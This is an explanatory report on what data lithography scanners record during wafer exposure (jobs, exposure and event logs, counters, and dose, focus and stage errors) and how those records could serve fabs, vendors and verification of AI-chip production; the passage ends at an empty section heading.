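# What data lithography scanners record, and where those data go

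## What does a lithography scanner do, and who wants its records?

Photolithography is the step of chipmaking that puts a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, called a reticle, and a lens projects a reduced image of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Most lithography machines in advanced chip factories, or fabs, are scanners. (This report also uses "fab" for the company that runs the factory.) A scanner moves the reticle and wafer in sync past a narrow slit of light, so the image sweeps across the coating. A stepper, the older and simpler design, exposes the whole image at once.

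Doing this to within a nanometre or so takes constant measurement. Zhang and Huang (2024), in *Photolithography Control System*, count dozens of networked processors and hundreds of thousands of sensors in one machine. Many of the readings matter only for the next fraction of a second, but the machine also keeps a record of the wafers it handled, the reticle and settings it used, and how the exposures went. Several parties have reasons to want that record.

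### One wafer's trip through the machine

A fab processes wafers in lots, which are batches of usually up to 25 wafers that share one identifier. Each lot arrives in a carrier at the track, a machine that normally stands beside the scanner and passes wafers to it by robot. The track coats each wafer with a light-sensitive layer called photoresist and bakes it.

Before the first wafer goes in, the scanner needs an exposure job, also called a recipe, which specifies the layout of the exposures, the reticle, the light energy, the focus and the alignment. RIT's *ASML Stepper* (2022), a manual for an old machine in a university cleanroom, shows these elements in a simple form because an operator types them in. The operator names the batch, picks the job and the layer, enters the number of wafers, and can adjust energy, focus and tilt. The machine reads a barcode on the reticle as the reticle leaves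 its carrier. The operator also marks the batch as production or as one of several tests that vary energy or focus across the wafer. A high-volume fab uses much the same entries, but a computer makes nearly all of them.

Bart Paarhuis of ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market, described the next steps on a modern scanner, the NXT:2050i, in a talk reported by Raaijmakers (2021). The machine first brings the wafer to the right temperature, since temperature is the hardest physical parameter to control, and clamps it to one of two movable tables. An alignment sensor then looks for marks on the wafer and compares their positions with two reference marks on a plate fixed beside the wafer. The comparison shows where the wafer lies and how its shape has changed, since earlier process steps stress the silicon and clamping bends it further. The NXT:2050i can measure 55 marks on each wafer while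 handling 295 wafers an hour. The university stepper needs only two marks and can use at most 25.

On the same table, a level sensor maps the height of the wafer surface, which can vary by up to a thousand nanometres. The scanner uses the map to control focus, the height of the surface relative to the plane where the image is sharp. The lens gives a sharp image only within a shallow range of heights, so the scanner has to correct the wafer's height and tilt as it exposes.

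The two tables then change places. One carries the measured wafer under the lens while the other takes a new wafer to the sensors, so the scanner can measure one wafer while it exposes another. Under the lens, seven sensors built into the reference plate detect marks on the reticle, which gives the reticle's position relative to the plate. The scanner has already measured the wafer's position relative to the same plate, so it can align the two.

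A scanner exposes a wafer one field at a time. A field, or shot, is the area that one exposure prints, and it may hold one large chip or many small ones. The largest field on the scanners in Nikon's *Lineup*, the Japanese maker's product list, is 26 by 33 millimetres. The lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, so the pattern on the reticle measures 104 by 132 millimetres, and the reticle has to travel four times as far as the wafer, in the opposite direction. A wafer holds almost 100 fields, according to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*. The wafer zigzags beneath the lens, so the machine scans some fields in one direction and others in the opposite direction.

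The scanner has to deliver the right dose to every field. Dose is the light energy reaching each unit of wafer area, measured in millijoules per square centimetre, and the wrong dose changes the width of the printed lines. The light in most scanners comes from a pulsed laser. Zhang and Huang describe dose control as the most tightly timed job in the machine, because the scanner has to measure the energy of individual pulses, adjust an attenuator and fire the laser in step with two moving stages.

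At 295 wafers an hour, a scanner finishes a wafer about every twelve seconds and a full lot in about five minutes. Nikon rates its fastest immersion scanner at 280 wafers an hour with 96 fields on each, which comes to nearly 27,000 exposures an hour.

The wafer then goes back to the track, which bakes it again and develops the resist, washing away either the exposed or the unexposed parts. The remaining resist acts as a stencil. Other machines etch the material under the openings or implant atoms into it, and then the fab strips off the resist.

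### Why a chip needs many passes, and several kinds of machine

That trip prints one layer, or only part of one. A chip is a stack of layers, and the wafer returns to lithography for each of them. Zhang and Huang put the number of layers at up to 30, while Raaijmakers speaks of perhaps 60 and adds that fabs now split some layers into several exposures, each with its own reticle. A wafer pass is one trip of one wafer through exposure. ASML uses this unit in its *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, where its chief executive says the energy its EUV machines use per wafer pass has fallen by 57% since 2018.

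The number of wafer passes is therefore much larger than the number of finished wafers. A scanner running at 295 wafers an hour would make 7,080 passes in a day, enough for 118 finished wafers at sixty passes each. The actual number would be smaller because scanners stop for maintenance and fabs use some passes on test wafers. A fab may also strip a badly printed layer and expose it again, which adds a pass without producing another wafer. Estimating chip output from passes requires knowing which layer each pass printed and why.

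Stacking layers also creates overlay, the error in position between a newly printed layer and the one beneath it. Paarhuis explained that when two layers sit slightly out of line, the features that should meet have less contact area, so resistance rises and the chip runs slower and uses more energy. The university stepper holds overlay to better than 50 nanometres. ASML's immersion scanners reached 3 nanometres in 2010 and about 1 nanometre with the NXT:2050i. The 1-nanometre figure is slightly optimistic because the test prints both layers on the same scanner. When ASML printed one layer on the NXT:2050i and the other on an EUV machine, its best result was 1.2 nanometres.

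Fabs mix machines in this way because no single type suits every layer. EUV scanners use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and print the finest patterns. Immersion DUV scanners use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Dry DUV scanners have air in that gap, use light at 193 or 248 nanometres, and print coarser layers. In the most advanced fabs, EUV machines print the first layers on the bare wafer, immersion machines print the next ones, and dry and older machines print the less critical layers after that. One wafer's history is therefore spread across many scanners, possibly from more than one vendor (the company that makes and services the machine).

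Only ASML makes EUV scanners. It also sells immersion and dry DUV machines, as well as systems for i-line, a longer wavelength of 365 nanometres. Nikon, a Japanese company, makes immersion scanners, dry scanners and i-line steppers. Canon, also Japanese, makes dry 248-nanometre scanners and i-line steppers but no immersion machines. Zhang and Huang list a fourth maker, SMEE of Shanghai.

It would be a mistake to treat EUV as the only type that matters for AI chips. A fab without EUV can print fine layers on an immersion scanner by splitting them into more exposures, at the price of more passes and tighter overlay. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, judge that China's several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026, for Huawei to package into AI accelerators. (A die is a single chip before packaging.)

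### The systems around the scanner

A scanner gets its instructions from the host, a fab computer that sends it jobs and receives its reports in message formats standardised by the industry body SEMI. The host is usually connected to the manufacturing execution system (MES), which tracks every lot through the factory and holds the plan of which step comes next. The MES also records what each lot number refers to. The scanner needs the job and reticle for each lot, but not information about whose chip it is or what the chip is for.

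The scanner also cannot measure the finished pattern. It can report the dose it delivered and the focus error it measured, but the lines appear only when the track develops the resist. Separate metrology tools then measure line width and overlay, commonly on a sample of wafers. Process control software compares the measurements with the targets and calculates small changes to the scanner's dose, focus or alignment for later lots. Some measurements come before exposure. Nikon sells a stand-alone alignment station, the Litho Booster, that measures the distortion of every wafer in advance and sends corrections to the scanner.

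According to Zhang and Huang, lithography machines synchronise their clocks over the network with a standard protocol, NTPv3, so that events, alarms and data from different tools carry comparable time stamps. This makes it much easier to match a scanner's records of a lot with those of the track and the metrology tools.

The scanner's vendor has a service organisation whose engineers install, maintain and repair machines at the fab. They may also connect to a machine remotely, where the fab permits it. The fab owns or operates the scanner, but the vendor has much of the knowledge needed to interpret its inner workings.

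### Who reads the records

The fab is the first to read the records and has the most to gain from them. It mainly uses them to improve yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If chips fail in a pattern that repeats in every field, the reticle is a likely cause; if they fail near the edge of the wafer, an engineer may check focus there. The fab also uses the records for traceability. When it finds that a reticle was dirty or that a machine had drifted for six hours, it can use time-stamped lot, wafer and reticle identifiers to list every lot that passed through in the meantime.

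Vendors care about the machine more than the product. Their engineers want to know why a scanner stopped, which part is wearing out and whether performance still meets the specification. They also use such data to improve the design. ASML's engineers once noticed that fields scanned upwards showed a particular pattern of overlay error and that fields scanned downwards showed the same pattern flipped. They traced it to the pellicle, a thin film that keeps dust off the reticle and bends under air pressure as the reticle accelerates. The error was between half a nanometre and one nanometre, and software on the scanner now predicts and corrects most of it. Vendors also have a commercial interest in how heavily customers use their scanners, apart from the need for repairs. ASML reported that its sales of service and field options rose by 26.2% in 2025, twice as fast as its machine sales, and gave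 heavier use of the machines by certain customers as one reason. It also reported that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest type of EUV scanner, High NA, by the end of 2025.

Governments and researchers have recently become interested in where the machines are and how much they produce. Location already matters for export control and is contested. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, reported a US suspicion, which ASML rejects, that an EUV scanner was operating in China. Production matters to people who study how states could verify an agreement to limit AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, of which six would track chip production and three would inspect fabs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors might check that a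 fab stays below a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. Scanner records are fairly direct evidence of the number, because they count wafer passes, but weaker evidence of the design, because a reticle's identifier does not reveal its pattern. The idea of using the records this way is still mostly an inference from what the machines log. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking EUV machines to find all the relevant fabs, but this involves the machines' locations, not their logs, and the study leaves the chip supply chain largely to other authors. It also warns that secret production could make any account based on known chips misleading. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such plants must be so large and complex, but expect that barrier to weaken if dangerous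 AI comes to need less computing power. Even at a declared fab, an inspector would be asking for some of the industry's most closely guarded data. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to verify that chips are free of tampering, suggests addressing that secrecy through neutral third parties and privacy-preserving data sharing.

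## What does a scanner write down while it exposes a lot?

The word "log" can mean several things on a scanner, so we distinguish four kinds of record. The exposure job contains the instructions for exposing a lot. A fab can store a job for years without running it, so a job alone is not evidence that anything was printed. The exposure log records what happened when the scanner ran the job. Event and alarm logs list what the machine's parts did, second by second, whether or not a lot was inside. Counters are running totals, such as wafers exposed or laser pulses fired.

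### What the fab orders

Two university cleanrooms have published instructions for writing jobs on the ASML PAS 5500, an old family of steppers. The labs run these machines on 100 and 150 mm wafers, while a modern fab uses 300 mm wafers. A current scanner has many more settings, but the basic entries are probably similar, since any such machine needs the position of each exposure, the reticle to use and the amount of light to deliver. The entries below come from RIT SMFL's *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* (2020).

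| Part of the job | Entries |
|---|---|
| Identity | Job name; free-text comment |
| Grid | Cell size in mm; dies per cell; how far to cover the wafer's edge; shift of the grid |
| Alignment | Name, type and position of each mark; which marks to prefer and which to keep as backup |
| Images | Image name; reticle ID; image size; image shift |
| Distribution | Which cells receive which image |
| Layers | Number of layers, up to 30; name of each |
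| Exposure, for each layer and image | Expose or skip; energy; focus; tilt; illumination mode; numerical aperture; sigma |

A cell is one step of the grid, including the narrow streets where a saw later cuts the dies apart. An image is the part of the reticle the machine exposes. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts, and sigma is the share of that cone the illumination fills.

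The reticle ID does not always identify the layer, because the image shift lets a lab put the patterns for several layers on one reticle. The number of dies per cell may also differ from the actual number of chips. UCSB Nanofab's *ASML Job Set-up procedure for Standard Jobs*, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggests that users can enter more than one die per cell to make the stepper expose incomplete fields at the wafer's edge. The machine will then expose any cell in which a whole die fits.

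The final order also includes settings made outside the stored job. On the PAS 5500, one job covers every layer of a design, and the operator starts a run from a separate screen. There, according to RIT, the operator can ask for a set number of wafers or for every wafer in the cassette. With the cassette setting, the order contains no wafer count. Any changes the operator makes to energy, focus or tilt are also part of the order. Newer machines can receive changes more often. Nikon Precision, Nikon's American subsidiary, lists an option called APC Communication that sends the scanner a fresh correction for each wafer. Working out what the fab ordered for a given wafer would require the job, the run settings and any later corrections.

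### What the machine records

The exposure log records the lots a scanner processes. One of the better public views of such data from ASML machines is in *Pattern Mining Enabled Scanner Event-based Quantitative Analysis of Lithography Scanner Productivity Performance* (Liu, 2022), a master's thesis written in ASML's customer support department. Liu used a table with basic information on each of 5,659 lots and describes eight of its many columns: the lot's identifier, its start date, its start time, its end time, the start of the first wafer, the end of the last wafer, and two yes-or-no entries for whether the reticle and the illumination changed. Liu received the table as a prepared dataset, so it may not match the file on the machine.

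For Canon, the most detailed public evidence is at the level of the wafer. Takiguchi and Kita, in a patent application that Canon filed in 2021, describe software that lists lots on one screen and then shows a chosen lot substrate by substrate, where a substrate is a wafer or a similar plate. Nikon's documents describe data for individual fields. The three vendors' machines are unlikely to differ this much, and each vendor has probably just published something about a different level.

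A scanner's event log records what happens on the machine. Li and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis*, show the log layout for a lithography machine whose maker they do not name. Each row has a machine number, a code for the type of event, a severity (low, medium or high), a description, and a time to the second. Liu's event table from ASML is much the same, with a description for the user and a separate explanation from developers. Most entries are not alarms. An event can be a normal operation, a warning, an issue or an error, and Liu notes that a reader without specialist knowledge can't tell which from the code. ASML has at least 12,000 event codes.

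Liu's logs held 2,672,428 events of 1,337 types. If the event table and the lot table cover the same running time, that is about 470 events per lot. The event table has no column for the lot, so Liu had to match events to lots by comparing time stamps, which took more than 20 hours of computing with an earlier intern's method. Liu learned late in the project that some relevant events were missing from the extract.

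Li and van Leeuwen tested whether event logs could reveal a fault in a wafer-handling robot. They used logs from 12 machines that had developed the fault, with about 23,000 to 107,000 messages per machine. They counted how often each type of event occurred each day and looked for days with unusual counts. Using all the event types, 215 to 437 per machine, the method flagged the fault on time for 5 of the 12 machines. When they kept only the 40 types that best tracked the robot's own position sensors, it flagged 11. In one example, an event began to appear before the sensors showed anything wrong. The sample is small and the machines were similar, but the result fits the purpose described in ASML's own projects. Shi's *Anomaly detection and diagnosis in ASML event log using attentional LSTM network* (2019) reports that ASML's test system records every event of a test to help engineers find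 the cause of a failure, and TU Eindhoven's *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML* describes the same use for machines in the field.

Working out what a machine was doing from its logged events takes some interpretation. ASML's *Data Science Internship*, an advertisement for a thesis project, describes software that assigns a state to a machine and a later process that reconciles those states. The student would train a model on event logs, machine tasks and, where available, logbooks, using the reconciled states as the correct answers.

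Counters have the least public documentation. Scanners almost certainly keep them, because parts such as lasers wear out with use and service engineers need to know how much they have been used. ASML's total for wafers run on High NA machines must also come from some kind of count, by either the machines or the customers. A total is compact and reveals little about the product, but it also has little context. For example, a wafer counter does not distinguish product wafers from test wafers unless someone designed it to. A count of laser pulses is hard to convert into a count of wafers, because the number of pulses per field depends on the dose and the scan speed, and the laser also fires during calibration.

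### From job to last wafer

The record of a lot begins when the host or an operator loads the job, which gives the scanner a lot name, a job name and usually a wafer count. These lot-level data are well documented. The PAS 5500 manuals show them entry by entry, and Liu's table includes the lot identifier and start time for newer machines. Consecutive lots can overlap, however. Nikon sells a function called Job Cascade that prepares the reticle and first wafer of the next job before the current job has ended, so an event log without lot names could leave it unclear which lot an event belongs to.

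Next the scanner identifies the reticle. The old stepper reads a barcode, and Nikon's software can enter the reticle's name in a table of the scanner's reticle library when someone inserts the case. This step is well documented, but there is less public evidence that the code then appears in the exposure log of every lot. A fab would want it there for traceability. The columns that Liu describes show only whether a lot involved a reticle change, though another column in Liu's table may hold the code. Nikon's machines also check reticles for particles and can compare the result with an earlier map to flag only new ones.

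The track then passes wafers to the scanner one at a time, and the scanner records data for each wafer. Liu's table includes the start time of the first wafer and the end time of the last, which implies that the scanner times each one. Li and van Leeuwen describe sensors that log the position of the loading and unloading robots. Nikon's scanners can also track the location and processing state of every wafer inside the machine, using a SEMI standard for substrate tracking.

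The scanner measures each wafer's alignment marks and fits the exposure grid to them. If a Nikon machine cannot find a search mark, it can try a substitute the fab defined in advance. *Categorical based feature modeling on a zero inflated performance measure* (Berghuis, 2017), a thesis about ASML's TWINSCAN NXT scanners, explains in general terms that the machine logs measurements during processing and can raise an error when one falls outside a threshold. The scanner may then have to repeat the measurement, reject the wafer or the whole lot, or stop.

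Berghuis describes the height map in more detail. The levelling software converts the sensor's readings into a height for each position on the wafer and divides the map into fields. For each field, it calculates the path that the wafer table should follow to stay in focus without exceeding limits such as its maximum acceleration. The scanner certainly makes this map, but it may save the full map, only a summary or nothing, because it needs the map only until it has exposed the wafer.

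Scanners may record the most detail during exposure, when they work field by field. The clearest evidence is a Nikon option called the Extended Exposure Logfile Analysis Function. The fab sets limits on how far the reticle and wafer can fall out of step during the scan, how much focus error can remain after correction, and how far the dose can be off. The software lists every shot that exceeded a limit, with the reason, and engineers can use it to investigate each lot. It could not do this unless the log held values for individual shots, so the option is good evidence that these machines keep a field-level log.

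It is less certain how far this extends to other machines. Nikon Precision's table marks the option as available for six older dry scanners, but not for its immersion scanners or newer dry ones. The newer machines may include the function as standard, use different software for it or lack it; the table does not show which. A newer scanner is unlikely to record less, because its tolerances are much tighter. For Canon, *Exposure apparatus, maintenance method therefor, semiconductor device manufacturing method* (Kurosawa, 2004) describes a scanner that classes a shot as an error when it cannot reach the required focus precision during the scan. *Lithography tool improvement at productivity and performance with data analysis* (Sugiyama, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2021) describes logging systems on Canon's exposure tools that can monitor every movement.

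A list of flagged shots also depends on the limits the fab sets. Loosening them shortens the list without improving the exposures. Someone checking a fab's work would want the values themselves, or at least the limits along with the list.

After the last field, the scanner returns the wafer to the track. Nikon offers an extra signal between the two machines that marks a wafer as rejected, so the track can tell it from a properly exposed one. The record of rejections is important for counting wafers, but it may be unreliable. Berghuis collected a year of error data from NXT scanners at customers' sites and wanted to include wafer rejections and lot aborts, but found that dataset inconsistent and left it out. The inconsistency may have come from the company's database rather than the machines' own logs.

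The scanner closes the lot after the last wafer, and Liu's table includes times for the end of that wafer and the end of the lot. These times are among the best documented in the sequence. Liu's thesis is about the interval between consecutive lots, which ASML calls lot overhead. ASML's engineers want to know which events make it longer.

### Which names the machine reads and which it repeats

Much of the value of these records depends on identifiers, very few of which the scanner generates itself. It copies the lot name and job name from the host or the operator, so it would also record a false lot name. On the PAS 5500, the batch ID is whatever name the operator chooses. RIT SMFL asks users to include their own name, a project number or a class name in the job name, but the scanner doesn't enforce this, though it does reject spaces.

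A batch marked as a test can print the same exposure in every field, just as a production batch would. RIT's manual explains how to run a test batch with no variation in energy or focus by setting the increment to zero. This is a convenient way to check a new reticle on a blank wafer.

The scanner can read a barcode on the reticle, but UCSB Nanofab explains that the user chooses the barcode's text and the mask maker prints it. The reading therefore shows only that the scanner loaded a reticle with that code. If a reticle has no barcode, the PAS 5500 lets the operator type in an ID, which the operator must do again each time the reticle goes into the machine. Nikon also offers readers for tags on the pod, the sealed box that carries reticles. A tag identifies the box, so it identifies the reticle correctly only if the right one is inside.

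Wafer identities often come from the track. Nikon's Linked Litho option passes information such as a substrate ID between the track and the scanner as each wafer moves from one to the other. Both machines then use the same ID, so the fab can follow one wafer through coating, exposure and development. Nikon Precision lists the option for all its immersion scanners and a range of dry ones. Without such a link, a machine can still identify a wafer by its place in the queue. *Lithography Apparatus, And Method Of Manufacturing Article*, a patent document on electron-beam machines, describes an earlier Japanese patent in which processing units pass on a lot number, a number for the loading order and a recipe number. The seventh wafer to arrive is then identified as the seventh of its lot, which is correct as long as nobody removes a wafer or changes the order upstream.

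The scanner also records its own observations, which are the arrival of a wafer, the positions of its marks, the shape of its surface, and the energy the laser delivered while the tables moved. A typing error or a false label is less likely to make these wrong than the names the scanner receives from elsewhere. Without those names, however, the observations show that the machine exposed a wafer at 10:05 but not which wafer it was.

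### Counting one lot

It matters which record a number comes from. Suppose, for example, that a fab sends a scanner a lot of 25 wafers, each with 96 fields. One wafer fails alignment, so the scanner returns it unexposed and the fab scraps it. The scanner exposes the other 24. The fab then finds a fault in the printed pattern on one of them, strips off the resist, recoats the wafer and sends it back for a second exposure.

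The first run produced 24 × 96 = 2,304 field exposures and the second produced 96, for a total of 2,400. The first run had 24 wafer passes and the second had one, but only 24 distinct wafers were exposed across the 25 passes.

| Count | Result | Record that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers in the original order | 25 | Lot size from the host or operator |
| Wafers loaded | 26 | Loading events from both runs |
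| Wafers rejected before exposure | 1 | Alignment error or reject signal |
| Wafer passes | 25 | Counter of exposed wafers, or exposure logs of both runs |
| Field exposures | 2,400 | Shot counter, or field entries in the exposure logs |
| Distinct wafers exposed | 24 | Wafer identities matched across both runs |

The lot size and the number of passes are both 25 by coincidence, because one wafer was never exposed and another was exposed twice. Someone who compared only these two figures would wrongly conclude that every wafer went through once.

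The scanner's records may not be enough to arrive at 24. If the fab runs the second exposure under a new lot name and the track doesn't pass on wafer identities, the exposure logs show one lot of 24 wafers and another of one wafer, with nothing to connect them. The fab's MES is the better source, since it has to send the wafer back for rework. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) uses an MES log from a Seagate factory with 10,865 records for 22 lots, each covering one lot at one process step. It splits the time into 14 components, including separate ones for aborted work and rework. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022) uses lot records from a Bosch fab that give the recipe, the machine, and the number of wafers in the lot at the start and end of each step. In the example,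 such a record would show 25 wafers at the start and 24 at the end, provided the fab removed the rejected wafer at that step.

An MES log also has gaps. Analysts who studied the Seagate data found discrepancies of 4%, attributed them to events that the system had missed or logged out of step, and excluded them. The fab compiles the MES log about itself, whereas the scanner's count comes from the machine that exposed the wafers, and each is a useful check on the other.

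Anyone who reads a total from a scanner also needs to know what the vendor's software counts as a wafer and as a shot. If a scanner stops halfway through a wafer, a shot counter could add 48, while a wafer counter has to add either one or nothing. Nikon's Quick Reticle Change lets a scanner expose a wafer through two reticles without taking it off the table. If the fab in the example had used it for every wafer, the 25 passes would have produced 4,800 exposures.

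### Keeping the log away from the controls

These counts also assume that the log is complete. Logging takes up network capacity, and it must not delay commands in a machine that has to act within milliseconds. *Network Architecture for Lithography Machine Cluster* (Slot, Van Kervinck and Kuiper, 2016, US patent 9,244,726) describes one way to deal with this in a cluster of electron-beam machines from the Dutch company Mapper, which write patterns directly with thousands of small beams and need no reticle. The patent is evidence of what engineers can build, but it does not establish how ASML, Nikon or Canon arrange their optical scanners.

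Each machine in the design has two physically separate networks, with their own cables and switches. A control unit sends commands to the machine's subsystems over the control network, on a schedule accurate to about a millisecond, and the subsystems reply the same way. While the machine runs, the subsystems also send measurements continuously, without waiting for a request, over the data network to a storage computer called the data network hub. Because the networks are separate, a burst of measurements can fill the data network without delaying commands. The control unit also sends the hub a copy of its commands and the replies, preferably over a one-way link, so the hub holds both the orders the machine received and what it did.

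The hub continuously logs everything, including low-level traces. Slot and colleagues want this so that engineers can diagnose a fault without reproducing it. The hub tags the data, preferably with the time and a job identifier. With a job tag, Liu would not have had to match events to lots by their time stamps. The pattern travels to the beams along a third path because it contains so much data, and it does not reach the hub with the logged data. Even a machine that receives its pattern electronically can therefore keep a full log of its work without including the design.

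For high-volume data, the patent suggests UDP, a fast protocol that sends packets without checking that they arrive. A lost packet could leave a gap in the record, and a reader would need sequence numbers or some other check to notice it. The hub can also store the software that the subsystems load when they start, along with updates to that software. An outsider could read logs from such a hub without connecting to the control network, but permission to write to the hub would be riskier, since altered start-up software could change how the machine runs.

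## What do the dose, focus and overlay data contain?

At field level, an exposure log mainly describes the dose, the focus, and how well the reticle and wafer stayed synchronized. The scanner calculates each from sensor readings and calibration values, so a reader needs to know what it measured and what it assumed. But the scanner usually doesn't measure overlay on product wafers.

### Dose

Every exposure has a set dose and a measured dose. The set dose is the energy the fab specified in the exposure job and any later correction. The measured dose is the energy the scanner calculates that it delivered.

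In a scanner with a pulsed laser, each point on the wafer collects a number of pulses while it crosses the slit of light. Liu, Wu and Qin (2008), in *A real-time exposure dose control algorithm for DUV excimer lasers*, give a simple formula for that number:

N = f × w / v

Here f is the pulse rate, w is the width of the slit in the scanning direction and v is the speed of the wafer. With illustrative values of 6,000 pulses a second, a 10 mm slit and a wafer moving at 800 mm/s, a point takes 12.5 milliseconds to cross the slit and receives 6,000 × 10 / 800 = 75 pulses. The dose is the sum of what those pulses deliver, so if each one delivers 0.4 mJ/cm², the point receives 75 × 0.4 = 30 mJ/cm².

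Laser pulses vary in energy, and the first few in a burst are the furthest from the intended energy. The laser stops firing while the wafer moves to the next field, fresh gas fills the discharge chamber, and the next pulses are up to 20% too strong. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on a 193-nanometre laser firing 4,000 pulses a second. To imitate a scanner, they fired 375 pulses per field and paused for a tenth of a second between fields. They first held the laser's voltage constant, then used the measurement of each pulse to set the voltage for the next. The table gives the largest difference between the required and the measured dose, as a percentage of the required dose.

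| Required dose (mJ/cm²) | Pulses per point | Largest error, constant voltage | Largest error, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 16.2% | 1.94% |
| 10 | 20 | 13.7% | 0.89% |
| 20 | 40 | 12.7% | 0.48% |
| 30 | 60 | 12.4% | 0.25% |
| 40 | 80 | 12.3% | 0.17% |
| 50 | 100 | 11.9% | 0.13% |

At 30 mJ/cm², the measured dose ranged from 28.35 to 33.73 at constant voltage and from 29.92 to 30.07 with feedback. Using more pulses reduced the variation in both cases, but without feedback it could not average out the strong pulses at the start of each burst. The laser is old and the figures will differ on a modern scanner, but feedback is still needed.

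A close match between set and measured dose is good evidence that the control loop worked, but weaker evidence of the energy that reached the resist. In the design that Liu and colleagues describe, the energy sensor sits among the illumination optics, before the light reaches the reticle and the projection lens. The machine calculates the dose at the wafer by multiplying the sensor's reading by the share of light that the remaining optics are supposed to transmit. If those optics start to transmit less and nobody recalibrates the machine, the controller will still keep the measured dose at 30 and the log will still show 30, but the wafer will receive less. The fab would notice the difference later, in the width of the printed lines.

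The formula also shows how hard it is to count wafers from laser pulses. To expose a whole field evenly, the scanner has to move the wafer by the length of the field plus the width of the slit. For a 33 mm field and the values above, that is 43 mm, which takes about 54 milliseconds and uses about 323 pulses. A wafer with 96 fields needs about 31,000 pulses. If the next layer needs 60 mJ/cm² and the pulse energy stays the same, the scanner has to halve its speed, and the wafer needs about 62,000 pulses. A scanner can also change the pulse energy. *Lithographic Scanning Exposure Projection Apparatus* (2000), a European patent, describes a controller that sets both the pulse energy and the scanning speed from the required dose and the pulse rate, to get the most wafers through the machine.

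The set dose may also vary across a wafer. Nikon Precision lists a function that lets the fab set separate dose, focus and levelling offsets for up to 255 shots in one job. Another function varies the dose along the scan, so each shot can have its own offset and slope. Fabs use these functions to compensate for other process steps that treat the middle and the edge of a wafer differently. On such a machine, a complete record of the set dose has to give the dose at each position on the wafer.

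Dose might also help tell layers apart. A given layer normally uses the same resist from lot to lot, and so roughly the same dose and illumination. Someone with exposure logs but no reticle names could perhaps group the wafer passes by these settings and estimate how many layers each product needs. This is an inference from how the settings work, and the method could not separate two layers with similar settings.

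### Focus and the movement of the stages

Focus data start from the height map that the level sensor makes before exposure. Under the lens, the scanner can raise, lower and tilt the wafer, but it can't bend the wafer to flatten a bump. It can only choose the position in which the surface under the slit lies closest to the plane of sharp focus. The error that remains is the focus residual:

residual(x, y) = h(x, y) − (z + a·x + b·y)

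In this formula h is the measured height at a point, z is the height of the best-fitting plane, and a and b are its tilts. Suppose the surface is 100 nanometres high at the left end of the slit, 160 in the middle and 180 at the right end. The best straight line passes through 107, 147 and 187, leaving residuals of −7, +13 and −7 nanometres. The fit therefore reduces a height difference of 80 nanometres to an error of at most 13. The wafer table also has to follow the fitted plane while moving at full speed. If the surface changes too abruptly for the table to keep up, the lag adds to the residual.

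The size of the error matters because the tolerance is small. In an older trade article, Starikov of Intel gave a process's total tolerance as 5% for dose and 120 nanometres for focus. If a quarter of each is allowed for variation across the wafer, the scanner has to hold dose to about 1.2% and focus to 30 nanometres. Tolerances on the finest layers are certainly tighter now.

As with dose, the residual depends on the machine's own measurements. If the level sensor misreads a height, the wafer table follows the wrong height and the residual still looks small. The plane of best focus can also shift as the lens warms up. Nikon Precision lists a lens controller that measures the effects of heat every few wafers and uses the results to adjust later lots. It also lists a separate routine that periodically recalibrates the autofocus. A focus record is easier to trust if it includes the times of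 these calibrations.

A large focus movement may also be deliberate. Nikon's Continuous DOF Expansion Procedure tilts the wafer along the scanning direction and moves it steadily up or down during the exposure, so each point passes through a range of focus heights. The technique, sometimes called focus drilling, widens the usable focus range for contact holes, the small openings through which layers connect. An analyst who did not know the fab had switched it on could mistake the movement for a fault.

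The other field-level errors come from the stages. The reticle and wafer always deviate slightly from perfect step as they move. Let e₁ be the position error of the image on the wafer at the first pulse a point receives, e₂ the error at the second, and so on up to the last pulse, N. Engineers summarise these errors with two figures, the moving average (MA) and the moving standard deviation (MSD):

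MA = (1/N) × Σ eₖ

MSD = √[ (1/N) × Σ (eₖ − MA)² ]

MA is the mean position error while a point is under the slit, and it shifts the printed image. MSD is the spread of the error around that mean, and it blurs the image. If four pulses land with errors of 1, 3, 1 and 3 nanometres, MA is 2 and MSD is 1. If they land with errors of −1, 1, −1 and 1, MA is zero and MSD is still 1, so the image is in the right place but just as blurred. Engineers call the figures "moving" because the window of pulses moves along the field with the slit.

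Whether a vibration mainly affects MA or MSD depends largely on its frequency. With the earlier example values, a point spends 12.5 milliseconds under the slit, which is the period of an 80 Hz vibration. A much slower movement hardly changes in that time, so it mostly affects MA. Movement much faster than 80 Hz mostly affects MSD, because it goes through many cycles and averages out.

It is harder to work out how a logged error affected the chip. Luce, Mougel and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of synchronization errors on overlay and CD control*, studied lateral vibrations on two ASML scanners, one at 248 nanometres and one at 193. In theory, 1 nanometre of MA moves the pattern by 1 nanometre, but they found no suitable experiment to confirm this and reported only the effects on line width (critical dimension, or CD). The effect of MSD on line width differed strongly between the 248 and 193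 nanometre processes, so the same logged MSD can mean more damage in one process than in another.

For some of its older machines, Nikon offered a tuning function that reduces the MSD and lets the fab choose between full speed and a half-speed precision mode for each job. According to Raaijmakers, ASML more than halved the overlay errors caused by stage movement on the NXT:2050i by using a stiffer wafer stage with built-in damping. Those errors vary from row to row and from field to field, which is a good reason to log the values for each field instead of an average for the wafer.

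### Alignment before exposure, overlay after it

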